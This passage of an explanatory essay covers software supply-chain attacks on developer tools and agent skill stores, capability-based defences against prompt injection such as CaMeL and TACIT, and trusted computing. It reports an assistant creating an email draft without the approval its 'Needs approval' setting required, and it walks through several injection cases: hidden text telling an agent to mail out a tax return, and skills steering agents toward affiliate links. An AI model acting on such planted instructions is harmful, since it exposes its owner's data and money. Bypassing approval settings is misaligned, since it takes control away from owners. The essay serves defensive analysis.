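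The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it privately on January 1. Cline did not act for more than five weeks, until Khan made it public on February 9. The team then removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes, but deleted the wrong npm token. They checked their work on npm's management page, which showed no active tokens. Nobody had tampered with the page, but it misled the team because it did not list the exposed token.

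On February 17 somebody used the token to publish Cline 2.3.0. The only changes from the previous release were a new version number and one line that installed OpenClaw. The release was available for about eight hours, and StepSecurity, a security company, put downloads at roughly 4,000, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Cline does not say who first noticed the tampering. An owner who thought to look could have seen the version number and found OpenClaw among their installed packages.

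Cline considers the harm low because OpenClaw is a legitimate project. That is fair, since the added line only installed OpenClaw, which normally needs a model and credentials before it can do much. But the same line could have installed anything. The security firm grith.ai, quoted by Krebs on Security, compared the incident to the confused deputy problem. Developers had authorised Cline to act for them, and Cline passed that authority to an agent they had never evaluated.

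### Malicious skills on ClawHub

In the first three incidents, outsiders misused a project's own release process or credentials, but on ClawHub, attackers could simply open an account and publish skills. *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026), by the security company Koi, describes an audit of all 2,857 skills on the site in early February. Koi found that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious and that 335 of those seemed to come from a single campaign.

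Most of the skills offered something people wanted, such as a summary of a YouTube video or a way to track a cryptocurrency wallet. Their instructions looked professional but required users to install another program first. On a Mac, that program was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals passwords, browser data and documents. On Windows, the program recorded keystrokes. A few skills worked differently. One was presented as a weather tool but copied the agent's stored credentials to an outside server, and two hid a back door deep inside code that otherwise seemed to work.

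By February 16 ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had more than doubled to 824. Their share of all skills had fallen to just under 8%. Koi sells protection against such skills, so it has a reason to make the threat look large, but it published the names of the original 341 for others to check. Koi did not count victims, so the number of people affected is unknown.

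The campaign also lasted much longer than the other attacks. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a server behind the first wave was still sending out malware more than three months after researchers had exposed it.

Owners had more warning signs here than in the other incidents. A skill's instructions are readable text, and a request to open a password-protected archive or paste a command into the Terminal is suspicious. Koi points out that the password also keeps antivirus software from scanning the archive's contents. But OpenClaw acknowledges that many users lack the time or expertise to review every skill. Some will never see the request, because an agent that can run commands may carry out the "prerequisite" itself.

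### ChainDrop, August 2026

The largest of these attacks began on August 4, 2026, when attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a package for storing data. Their worm, ChainDrop, spread itself by stealing the credentials of developers who installed an infected package and using them to infect the packages those developers published (Muncaster, 2026, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*).

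According to Likhith's *ChainDrop npm Worm* (2026), the worm infected 2,212 versions of 444 packages in under four hours, but other counts differ. The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026) cites one company that had verified 79 packages and another that reported at least 868, and adds that nobody could reproduce the wider totals from a complete public list. Automated systems download the same packages repeatedly, so the two billion monthly installs in Muncaster's headline represent far fewer than two billion people.

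The infected releases had valid provenance, unlike the Nx fakes. The attackers had put their code into the official source and let the project's own build process publish it, so the signed provenance statement was accurate. OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, explains that "provenance attests build integrity, not source integrity".

ChainDrop also hid in AI agents by adding hooks to Claude Code and VS Code, according to The Hacker News. A hook is a command that a tool runs automatically at certain moments, so removing the infected package might not remove the worm. The owner could restart the worm later just by opening a trusted agent. Unit 42 found 453 public repositories that matched the worm's way of storing stolen data. The attackers could redirect every copy of the worm to new servers without updating it, and did so on the first day.

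Another attack followed in October, when hackers used stolen GitHub credentials to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to many different language models. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they used the credentials to both submit and approve the releases.

### Many small risks

An illustrative calculation shows how small risks add up. Suppose that a computer has 1,000 software components, that each has a 0.01% chance of being compromised in a given year, and that the components are independent. Each one stays clean with a probability of 0.9999, so the chance that at least one is compromised is

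1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5%.

The 0.01% is invented, and the result doesn't show whether the owner would install the bad version. The malicious Nx packages were on npm for only four hours, so they could affect only people who installed or updated Nx in that time.

The least realistic assumption is that components are compromised independently. One maintainer may publish dozens of packages, and many projects use the same build service. If the 1,000 components came in 100 groups of ten, and each group were compromised as a whole or not at all, the chance of any compromise in a year would fall to about 1%, but each incident would affect ten components. The expected number of compromised components would stay at 0.1 a year.

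A worm also raises the risk to individual packages. Before August 4, a package with a careful maintainer might have seemed very unlikely to be compromised, but that chance rose sharply if the maintainer had keyv installed. The 9.5% could therefore be too high or too low, and a better estimate would require data on which packages share maintainers, credentials and build systems.

### What each remedy would have stopped

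The table below assumes that each remedy was already in force, and that the owner's software refused anything that failed the check.

| Incident | Provenance | Reproducible builds | One-week delay | Store review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | No | No | Probably | Doubtful |
| Nx | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Cline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| ClawHub skills | No | No | Some | Many |
| ChainDrop | No | No | Yes | Probably |

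Provenance works when an attacker has stolen a publishing token but hasn't got into the source. This was the situation in the final step of the attacks on Nx and Cline, and both projects have since stopped using long-lived npm tokens and tied their releases to an identifiable build. Nx also requires a person to approve each release. This is sensible because it might catch malicious code that has reached the source, but the LiteLLM attack shows that a thief with the right credentials can also give the approval.

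A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file. Independent volunteers can then rebuild a package and compare it with the published one, without trusting the build service. After its incident, Cline similarly compared version 2.3.0 with the previous release file by file, and found that the main program was identical and only the settings file had changed. Comparing the package with its source before anyone installed it would have revealed the extra line. This method doesn't help when the source is malicious, as it was with Amazon Q and ChainDrop.

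Reproducible builds are not enough to defeat Thompson's trick either, because everyone who uses the same corrupted compiler will get the same corrupted file. David A. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation later described a way to detect the trick. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler. If the two differ, something is wrong. To escape notice, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways.

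Waiting to install new releases is the easiest remedy, and it would have worked best against these incidents. Ampcus Cyber's *Chain Drop* recommends a setting in recent versions of npm that refuses any release younger than a chosen age. Researchers exposed the Nx, Cline and ChainDrop releases within a day, so a one-week delay would have kept them all out. Blocking the Amazon Q release would have required a similar delay of more than one day for VS Code extensions.

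Automated scanners could still discover attacks if everyone waited to install new releases. One run by Socket, the security company where Gooding and colleagues work, flagged the Nx packages quickly, and it would do the same if nobody had installed them. A more serious problem is that a delay also holds back urgent security fixes. Owners need a way to let those through, and an attacker could try to disguise a malicious release as an urgent fix.

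Store review is the only one of the four that deals directly with a publisher who was malicious from the start. After the February reports, ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal and a tool called ClawScan. This probably removed most of the crude malicious skills, but Unit 42 studied the site from February to May and still found five available for download. One contained the same kind of fake prerequisite as the original campaign and had passed the automated check. Another contained 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files.

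Two of the five contained no conventional malware. One, called money-radar, offered financial advice but instructed the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server and always use the links provided, which earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time, so a reviewer who approved the skill could not know what it would later recommend. The other directed agents to pool their owners' cryptocurrency in a scheme that benefited its operator. A scanner looking for harmful code would find little in either, because the harm comes from the instructions given to the agent.

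ClawHub deleted all five, and in June it announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills. OpenClaw described the VirusTotal scans as only one layer of defence. It also took on an adviser, Jamieson O'Reilly, who had earlier shown how easy it was to mount an attack through ClawHub. Stricter review would catch more malicious skills, but it would also give whoever runs the store more say over what owners can install. Android's rules on registering developers raise the same issue for a whole phone.

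All four remedies are meant to keep malicious code off the device. Strumpflohner also advises developers to keep fewer secrets on their machines in readable form, which limits what a malicious install script can steal if it does run.

### Who could see, limit and stop a tampered tool

Owners could see which versions they had installed, and sometimes a trace such as an unfamiliar repository, but they usually knew where to look only after a public warning. They could limit the damage by delaying updates, using a sandbox and keeping credentials elsewhere. They could stop further damage by removing the software and replacing every exposed credential, though this would not recover stolen data. Maintainers and registries could withdraw a bad release, but installed copies stayed on computers until the owners removed them.

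Anyone who held or had stolen the right to publish an update could change these answers without the owner knowing. The publisher of money-radar did not need an update, because the skill fetched new instructions each time the agent used it.

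## Capability-based designs for agents

Provenance checks and delayed updates aim to keep malicious code off a device, while capabilities limit what that code can do if it gets in. A program built on capabilities starts with no access and receives only the files, addresses and tools its task requires. Researchers were building operating systems on this idea in the 1970s, and since 2025 several groups have applied it to AI agents.

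### A compiler with two masters

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) explains the case for capabilities with a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler stored in a system directory called SYSX, and they could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in SYSX, so the company let it write to any file there, including the billing records. When a customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system checked that the compiler could write to that file and let it overwrite the bills.

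The customer had no right to change the billing file, and the compiler had that right only because it needed to write statistics. Hardy concludes that the compiler acted for two parties, with authority from each, and had no way to indicate which authority it was using for a particular write. The ping attack on Claude Code worked in much the same way, with a language model as the deputy.

None of the obvious fixes worked. The compiler could have refused to write to any file in SYSX, but some customers had good reason to put output there. It could have refused to write to the billing file by name, but then it would have needed an update whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but soon found programs that needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen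 "and"s and "or"s.

Tymshare's system, like Windows and macOS today, kept names and permissions separate. The customer supplied a file's name, and the system checked whether the compiler had permission to use that file. A capability combines the name and the permission. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds one capability for the statistics file, and a customer who wants debugging output gives it a capability for the file that should receive the output. The compiler doesn't need to check anything, because the customer has no capability for the billing file and so can't pass one on.

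Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that the two approaches are fundamentally different. Shortening a permission list is therefore not the same as using capabilities. An agent with its own Windows account has fewer permissions than its owner, but all of those permissions still apply to every request, including one that an attacker has inserted.

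### Choosing a file as permission

A system that gives programs almost no access needs an easy way to grant more. Asking the owner to approve each file would cause the fatigue that already weakens permission prompts. The designers of CapDesk, an experimental desktop of the early 2000s, noticed that people already indicate which file a program should have when they pick it in an "Open" window.

On an ordinary desktop, choosing a file in a program's file window only identifies the file the owner wants, because the program could already open it. CapDesk moved this window into a trusted part of the system called the powerbox. When a program requests a file, the powerbox displays the owner's files, which the program can't see. When the owner picks one, the powerbox gives the program a capability for that file alone, so the owner doesn't need a separate step to grant access.

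Polaris, from HP Labs, applied the method to existing Windows XP programs. It ran each program in a restricted account. When the owner chose a file, Polaris copied it to a place the program could reach, then copied any changes back to the original. Mac apps in Apple's sandbox also receive files through a window that macOS controls.

The powerbox suits agent tasks better when the owner can pick out what the agent needs. An owner who says "summarise this letter and send it to Ana" can drop the letter onto the agent's window and pick Ana from the address book, and those two choices give the agent all the access it needs. An owner who asks for last quarter's revenue may not know where the sales report is and wants the agent to search for it. The agent then needs access to a folder, or at least to a search service, before anybody can choose the file.

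### One letter, two kinds of authority

Suppose the letter to Ana contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to find the owner's tax return and email it to a stranger. The table compares what an agent could then reach. The middle column assumes that the agent runs under its owner's account, with mail and contacts already connected. That column would be shorter on a Mac, because macOS grants access folder by folder.

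| Resource | Ambient authority | Capabilities for this task |
|---|---|---|
| The letter | Read, change or delete it | Read it |
| Other files, including the tax return | Any that the owner's account can open | None |
| Mail | Read, delete, and send to anyone | Send one message to Ana |
| Address book | Every entry | Ana's address |
| Internet | Any site | The model provider, if the model runs in the cloud |
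| Other programs | Start any of them | None |

In the right-hand column, the tax return stays on the disk even if the hidden instruction completely fools the agent. But somebody has to turn one sentence from the owner into that column before the agent reads the letter. In 2025, Google DeepMind proposed a method for this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, with a system called CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Later researchers have often used it as a point of comparison.

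### How CaMeL handles the letter

CaMeL builds on a design that Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, had put forward in 2023. It uses two language models, one that can act and one that reads untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how DeepMind's version works. With the letter to Ana, it would go roughly as follows:

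1. The planning model receives the owner's request and a description of the available tools, but never the letter. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program opens the letter, has it summarised, looks up Ana's address and sends her the summary.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs this program. When it opens the letter, it tags the text with where it came from and who may read it.
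3. The quarantined model reads the letter, including the white text, and writes a summary. It has no tools. Even if it accepts the hidden instruction, it can't open the tax return or send anything.
4. The interpreter stores the summary without showing it to the planning model. The summary inherits the letter's tags.
5. Before the interpreter sends the message, it runs a policy, a small function that looks at the recipient, the text and their tags, and then allows or refuses the call. Here the address came from the owner's contacts. If the policy also permits Ana to read what was in the letter, the message goes out.

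The attack fails because the program contains no step that opens the tax return, and nothing in the letter can add one.

The tags matter when the owner doesn't have Ana's address and tells the agent to take it from the letter. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and the white text could cause it to return the stranger's. The program would then run as planned but send the summary to the stranger. DeepMind's researchers pointed out this flaw in the 2023 design, and Willison admits that it was new to him. In CaMeL, the address carries the letter's tags, so the policy can block its use or require the owner's approval first.

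CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, using the term more loosely than Hardy does. The tags record where a piece of data came from and who may read it, whereas a capability in Hardy's sense is something a program holds that lets it act. CaMeL's interpreter may be able to open every file and write to anyone, and only the plan and the policies restrict it. Also giving it narrow tools, such as one that can email only Ana, would bring the design closer to the right-hand column of the table.

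Using two models could also help with privacy. The planning model needs to be powerful, so it will often run in a data centre, but it receives only the request. A smaller quarantined model could read the letter on the owner's computer, so the letter would never leave that computer.

### What the protection costs

DeepMind tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do routine work in simulated banking, office, chat and travel software while attackers hide instructions in the data. In June 2025 it reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, slightly fewer than the 84% completed by an undefended agent. Results depended heavily on the planning model, however. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reprints DeepMind's figures for two models. CaMeL completed 74.3% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o4-mini but only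 1.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all four kinds of software, one attack out of 963 succeeded with o4-mini and none with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Other groups have since rerun CaMeL and found that it reduces task completion much more than first reported. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In *Kairos* (2026), an undefended agent completed 82.7% of the ordinary tasks, and 47.0% of the attacks on it succeeded. With CaMeL, fewer attacks succeeded, but the agent completed fewer than half the tasks. Both groups were proposing rival designs, and the SecureClaw researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their own test, so these results may understate CaMeL's performance.

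The most informative rerun is in *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), because it separates the effect of the fixed plan from that of the policy checks. The rerun gave CaMeL 16 banking tasks, three times each, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 66.7% with the policies switched off and 37.5% with them on. The checks before each tool call seem to cause much of the loss, though 16 tasks is a small sample.

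The fixed plan provided most of the protection. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the plan would never have called, so no check was necessary. Even with the policies off, the attacker succeeded in only one of the 240 attacked runs that finished with GPT-5.2. In that run, the owner had told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model therefore wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named, which let the attacker choose the tool. With the policies on, every attack failed in the runs that finished.

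Garby and colleagues recover some of the lost usefulness by letting the planning model approve certain risky uses of data in advance. If the owner asks the agent to pay a bill, the plan can specify that the amount will come from the bill before any model has read the bill. Their agent completed 75% of the same banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and across three models it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. This is a much better trade-off between usefulness and security than CaMeL's, but so far it has been tested only on banking tasks.

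### Several agents, and agents that use the screen

Combining several protected agents can undo the protection. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL. One read a database, one sent messages, and the third coordinated the other two. Their task was to send a colleague a summary of some job applications over Slack. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

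The first agent and the coordinator both handled the planted text safely, as data. But the coordinator then put the summary into a plain-language request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added the email, even though each agent had followed its own rules.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending the instruction and the untrusted data through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and never with the fix. The benchmark's attacks rarely exploited the gap, but an attacker who knew about it could target it, as the researchers did. The fix made the agents somewhat less useful, but the loss was smaller with the strongest models.

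Screens cause a more basic difficulty, because an agent that works through the screen normally looks again after every step, while CaMeL's planning model has to write the whole plan without looking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the planning model write branches for many situations in advance, such as closing a cookie notice if one appears. When the program runs, a quarantined model looks at the screen and reports whether there is a notice, and the interpreter takes the matching branch. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for AgentDojo tasks, and roughly half of each plan never ran.

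The researchers report that the method retains up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop programs. For that figure, a task counted as done if any of five attempts succeeded. On a single attempt, the same system completed 28.4% of the 109 tasks. An owner would get results closer to the single-attempt rate, because making several attempts would require somebody to identify the successful one, and an email sent during a failed attempt can't be taken back.

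The design also had to drop its policies. A tool called "send email" has a fixed meaning, so a policy can check the recipient, but a click at a certain point on the screen might send a message, delete a file or open an advertisement, depending on what is there. Without policies, an attacker still can't add steps to the plan but can influence which of its branches runs. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and when the agent tried to close the notice, it opened a site the attacker had chosen. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and using a second model as a check, and found attacks that got past both.

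An owner can limit an agent much more strictly when it calls a mail tool than when it clicks around in a mail program. This supports the argument in *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* that apps should offer agents a separate set of commands.

### AgentBound, TACIT and Endo

CaMeL controls how an agent uses its tools, but the tools are programs, and some are malicious. Many agents now reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server, and it often runs on the owner's computer with all the owner's powers. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that claims to look up places on Google Maps but sends the requests to a second, disguised address in its code.

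AgentBound, which first appeared in October 2025, gives each server a manifest like an Android app's, listing the files, network addresses and other resources it needs. A separate program runs the server and blocks access to anything not on the list. The researchers collected the 296 most popular servers and showed that software could write the manifests from the servers' source code. They sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers, and those who replied judged 80.9% correct without changes. The checks added 0.6 milliseconds on average.

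Bühler and colleagues call the entries in a manifest capabilities, but by Hardy's definition they are permissions on a list. A mail tool with permission to contact the mail service can do so for every request, whoever is behind it. AgentBound would stop the fake map server from contacting its second address, unless the manifest listed that address. But if a hidden line in a letter led the agent to email the tax return to a stranger, AgentBound would not stop a genuine mail tool from sending it. Its great advantage over the stricter designs is that existing servers run under it without modification.

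TACIT, a system by Odersky and colleagues, uses capabilities in the original sense. The agent writes its actions as code in a version of the programming language Scala, and the compiler works out which capabilities each part of the code could use. The agent might receive a capability for one folder that stops working at the end of a block of code. Confidential files arrive in a wrapper. The agent's code can process what is inside, for example by having a trusted local model summarise it, but before the code runs, the compiler rejects any that would send the contents elsewhere.

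TACIT also shows the owner confidential results that it hides from the agent. If the agent prints a confidential summary, the owner sees the text on the screen, but the agent receives only asterisks. This is a welcome change from most of the agents described so far, which have access to at least as much information about a task as their owners do.

In tests with 131 attempts to extract secrets, the wrapper stopped every leak. Without it, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two attempts and the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 in eleven. Sonnet resisted most of the attacks by itself, so an owner using MiniMax would have depended more on the wrapper.

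Endo applies similar principles to JavaScript. A program running under Endo starts with no access to files or the network and can use only the objects it is given. Kris Kowal, the technical lead of Familiar, an agent project based on Endo, wrote on Hacker News that the main danger is that anyone who receives a capability can pass it on, and agents with no reputation to protect might share theirs widely. He advises designers to assume that every agent in a network will end up with every capability that any of them receives, and to make capabilities revocable from the start. The usual way is to hand out a go-between that forwards requests to the real file or service until the owner switches the go-between off.

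An AgentBound manifest has no such problem, because it applies to one server and the server can't pass it on. But being able to pass on a narrow piece of authority also makes capabilities useful when one agent employs another. If the messaging agent in the Slack example had received only the power to write to Julie, the planted instruction could not have made it send the data to anyone else.

### Who writes the rules, and who can change them

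CaMeL's checks are only as good as its policies. Willison describes these as rules that users would set, which makes him nervous. He has worked on application security for two decades and says he still hasn't fully figured out the permission system of Amazon's cloud. DeepMind's paper concedes that writing and maintaining policies burdens users.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, classify CaMeL differently. They write that the policies in the existing system are part of the architecture and are the same for every user. This spares users the burden of deciding what to permit, but also takes away their choice. They give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. It would annoy a traveller who books through a specialist agency, and it would be too loose for someone who never wants an agent to share those details.

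Their survey covers 21 research systems that do let individual users set permissions. Only six clearly allow users to change or revoke a permission, and two of those allow it only between sessions. This is a serious omission, because an owner who gives an agent access to a folder for one task may well want to revoke that access when the task is over. No system in the survey combined low user effort, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement, although several managed two of these.

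The researchers also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. These were better at letting users edit permissions, but had other faults:

- Claude's chatbot has a setting called "Needs approval". With this selected, Claude still created an email draft without asking, and a log showed that it had marked the action as not requiring approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July.
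- Claude Cowork offered no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder. New sessions started without it, but an old session kept the access and could use it again if the owner reopened it.
- Codex let users turn automatic review by a language model on or off, but only for all tools at once.
- ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that fell under a permission, with no way to approve in advance.
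- ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on OpenAI's servers, had no permission settings for that browser.

Claude's behaviour is the most troubling of these because the agent can infer approval from the conversation. This gives the owner less protection than the setting's name suggests, and an attacker's text might influence the inference. Companies update these products often, so the details may have changed since.

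*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a promising safeguard to CaMeL by checking the whole plan before any tool runs. The software converts the planning model's program into a simplified map of everything it might do, then tests the map against rules about the order of events. For instance, a company could require a person's approval before any agent disconnects a computer from the network. If some path through the plan breaks a rule, the software describes that path to the planning model, which tries again. A rejected plan does no harm because no tool has run. Because the map simplifies loops, the software may also reject some safe plans.

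CaMeLoT can use a model to draft its rules from ordinary language. This makes the rules easier to write, but someone still has to confirm that the formal version matches what the owner meant.

### Where capabilities stop helping

Even a perfect set of capabilities does not prevent all harm. In the example, the white text might cause the quarantined model to write that a payment deadline has passed, or that Ana should visit a certain website to confirm her details. The agent then sends a false summary to the right person from the owner's address. Every check passes, and Ana has more reason to believe the message than if a stranger had sent it. The owner could catch this by reading the summary before it is sent, but that removes some of the benefit of having an agent.

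The two attacks that got past Garby and colleagues' agent were of this type. The owner had asked the agent to pay according to the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. DeepMind's researchers met the same case and excluded it from the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop. That seems fair, since a record of where data came from can't show whether a bill is honest. Similarly, the read-only access that would have protected Summer Yue's email would not help someone who wants an agent to delete old messages but worries that it will delete the wrong ones.

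Older software is a practical obstacle. Hardy warned that systems which added capabilities to traditional permissions sometimes suffered "more from the combined disadvantages than benefitted from the combined advantages". He thought capabilities had to be the foundation, as they were in KeyKOS, the operating system he helped to build. Personal computers are not built that way. A normal mail program, for instance, is built to access the whole mailbox, so someone has to write a narrower tool for each app. For TACIT this took a few hundred lines of code for each kind of task, plus about 1,000 shared lines, which is manageable. But TACIT's guarantees end when the agent starts an outside program, and much of what agents do on a computer involves doing so.

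The enforcing software can also contain mistakes. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes failed to track its tags correctly. For example, when it inserted untrusted text into a longer text, the result could count as trusted. In response, they wrote their own interpreter, with computer-checked proofs that information can't leak past its labels except where the program explicitly allows it.

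Those proofs assume that the computer runs the interpreter as written, and every other design here makes the same assumption about its own software. Odersky and colleagues list what TACIT's users have to trust, including the compiler, the library of capabilities, the software that runs the finished code and, if there is one, the local model that reads confidential files. All of these depend on the operating system, which could change a tag in memory or display a different plan from the one that runs. The powerbox also protects a file only if the window really belongs to the system. Capabilities therefore reduce how much an owner has to trust the agent, but the owner still has to trust the layers beneath it as much as before.

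### Who could see, limit and stop an agent with capabilities

An owner could see the agent's plan before it ran if the product displayed it and the owner could read it. The interpreter could also record every tool call. The owner could limit the agent by choosing what to give it, while the product's developer wrote the tools and usually the policies. The owner could stop the agent by closing the interpreter or revoking the agent's capabilities, where the design allowed that.

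The developer could loosen a policy or expand what a tool can do in an update without visibly changing the plan. Whoever controlled the operating system could bypass the interpreter, and so could an attacker who got a tampered version of it onto the machine.

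## The trusted computing dispute and Microsoft's Palladium

CaMeL, TACIT and the other capability designs assume that the computer runs their software as written. By 2002 the PC industry was promoting a way to check that assumption, using a security chip with which a computer could prove to an outsider what software it had started. Supporters called this trusted computing. In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called it "treacherous computing" and asked whom a computer should take its orders from. Over the next three years, people argued mainly about cases where the owner and a software company would answer that question differently.

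### How the chip records a start-up

The chip is called the Trusted Platform Module, or TPM. In 2003 its specification passed from an alliance called TCPA to the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body whose members included AMD, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft. The designers wanted the chip to add no more than about a dollar to the price of a PC, so it does very little. It stores keys, performs some cryptography and keeps a few registers that record how the computer started.

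The chip also depends on software on the PC to take measurements and send them to it. It records them but cannot determine what they describe. Norbert Pohlmann, of Germany's Institute for Internet Security, calls it a common misconception that a TPM measures, monitors or controls anything.

A measurement is a hash, a short number computed from a piece of software in such a way that changing even one bit of the software gives an unrelated number. During start-up, each component measures the next one before handing control to it. Software can't write a value of its choice into the register. It can only submit a measurement, which the chip combines with what the register already holds:

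new value = hash(old value joined with the measurement)

In a toy version, every value has two digits, the "hash" is the remainder after division by 97, and the register starts at 00. On an untouched PC, the measurements are 41 for the firmware, 26 for the boot loader (the program that loads the operating system) and 58 for the kernel. On a second PC, an attacker has replaced the boot loader with one whose measurement is 73.

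| Step | Untouched PC | PC with an altered boot loader |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 0041 gives 41 | 0041 gives 41 |
| Boot loader | 4126 gives 52 | 4173 gives 02 |
| Kernel | 5258 gives 20 | 0258 gives 64 |

Both PCs run the same kernel, but the final values are 20 and 64, because each value depends on everything that came before.

Once the altered boot loader is running, it can report a false measurement of the kernel, but it can't undo the measurement already taken of itself. In the toy version, it could still hide the change by submitting 14 as the kernel's measurement, since 0214 gives the expected value of 20. A real hash function prevents this because nobody knows a practical way to find a number that would bring the register back to the expected value.

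The weakest point is the first piece of firmware, which runs before anything can measure it. If that code submits false measurements, the chip will record them.

### Refusing software and recording it

This procedure, called measured boot, lets any software start and only records what ran. The second PC therefore starts normally and ends up with 64 in its register, which has no effect until somebody acts on the number. With secure boot, the firmware checks each component's digital signature against a list of keys and refuses to start anything that fails, so it would have stopped the second PC at the boot loader. A PC can use both mechanisms.

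Secure boot's effect on an owner depends on who chooses the keys. In Boing Boing's *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (2012), the writer Cory Doctorow distinguishes "lockdown" from "certainty". Under lockdown, the machine runs only systems signed by parties its maker trusts. Under certainty, the owner chooses which signers to trust and can use the chip to check whether the system came from one of them. The hardware could be the same in both.

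### Sealed storage and remote attestation

The TPM's record has two main uses. One is sealed storage, in which the chip encrypts a secret so that it can be recovered only when the register holds a particular value. Suppose the first PC seals its disk's key under the value 20. If an attacker replaces the boot loader, the register reaches 64 and the chip won't release the key.

Legitimate updates change the value too. *A Trusted Open Platform*, by five Microsoft architects including England and Lampson, suggested that the old kernel could reseal its secrets for a new kernel that carried the right signature. This is convenient, but it lets whoever can sign updates produce a kernel that can access the secrets.

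Remote attestation lets another computer check the record. If a bank wanted to know what a customer's PC was running, the exchange would go roughly like this:

1. The bank's server sends the PC a random number as a challenge.
2. The chip signs the number and its register values with a private key that never leaves the chip.
3. The PC returns the signed report, along with a certificate showing that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
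4. The server checks the certificate, the signature and the random number. The number prevents the PC from reusing a report from before somebody tampered with it.
5. The server compares the register value with those it accepts. It might go ahead if the value is 20 and refuse if it is 64.

The report identifies the software but does not indicate whether it is acceptable. The bank chooses to accept 20 and reject 64, and it could just as easily reject a harmless program it disliked.

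A unique key in every PC would also let companies track people across websites. To prevent this, Microsoft proposed that independent firms check the chip's real key once and then issue any number of pseudonyms. Such a firm could still link the pseudonyms to the machine, so the user would have to trust it.

### What Microsoft planned

Microsoft announced Palladium in June 2002 and renamed it the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base in 2003. Like the 1972 Air Force study, England and colleagues considered ordinary operating systems too large to trust, and they didn't think added security features would fix this. In addition to the chip, they proposed a second, much smaller kernel, called the nexus, that would run beside Windows. Modified processors would prevent Windows from accessing the nexus's memory. Protected connections would carry keystrokes to programs on the nexus and those programs'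 output to the screen.

*An Overview of Palladium*, a set of slides by Microsoft's Brian LaMacchia for a talk at MIT, lists "nightmare scenarios" in which a virus trades a random stock or posts the user's tax records to a public newsgroup. With Palladium, a stock trading program could keep its login details sealed, show the trade through the protected display and wait for a keypress that no other program could fake. The broker could use attestation to check that the order came from this program and not from a virus.

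Microsoft promised in its *Next-Generation Secure Computing Base - Technical FAQ* (2003) that existing software would still run, that anyone could write programs for the nexus without the company's approval, and that "machine owners are in complete control of their machines". It also promised to publish the source code of the trusted part for review.

In the document, Microsoft was more candid about two of the critics' points. It acknowledged, as Stallman had said, that Palladium would not stop viruses by itself, since everything in the Windows half would go on as before. It also insisted that Palladium was not digital rights management (DRM), software that enforces a publisher's rules on somebody else's machine, but agreed that companies could build DRM on top of it. Microsoft argued in its defence that individuals could use the same mechanism, for example to control what happened to their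 medical records on another person's computer.

### Security for whom?

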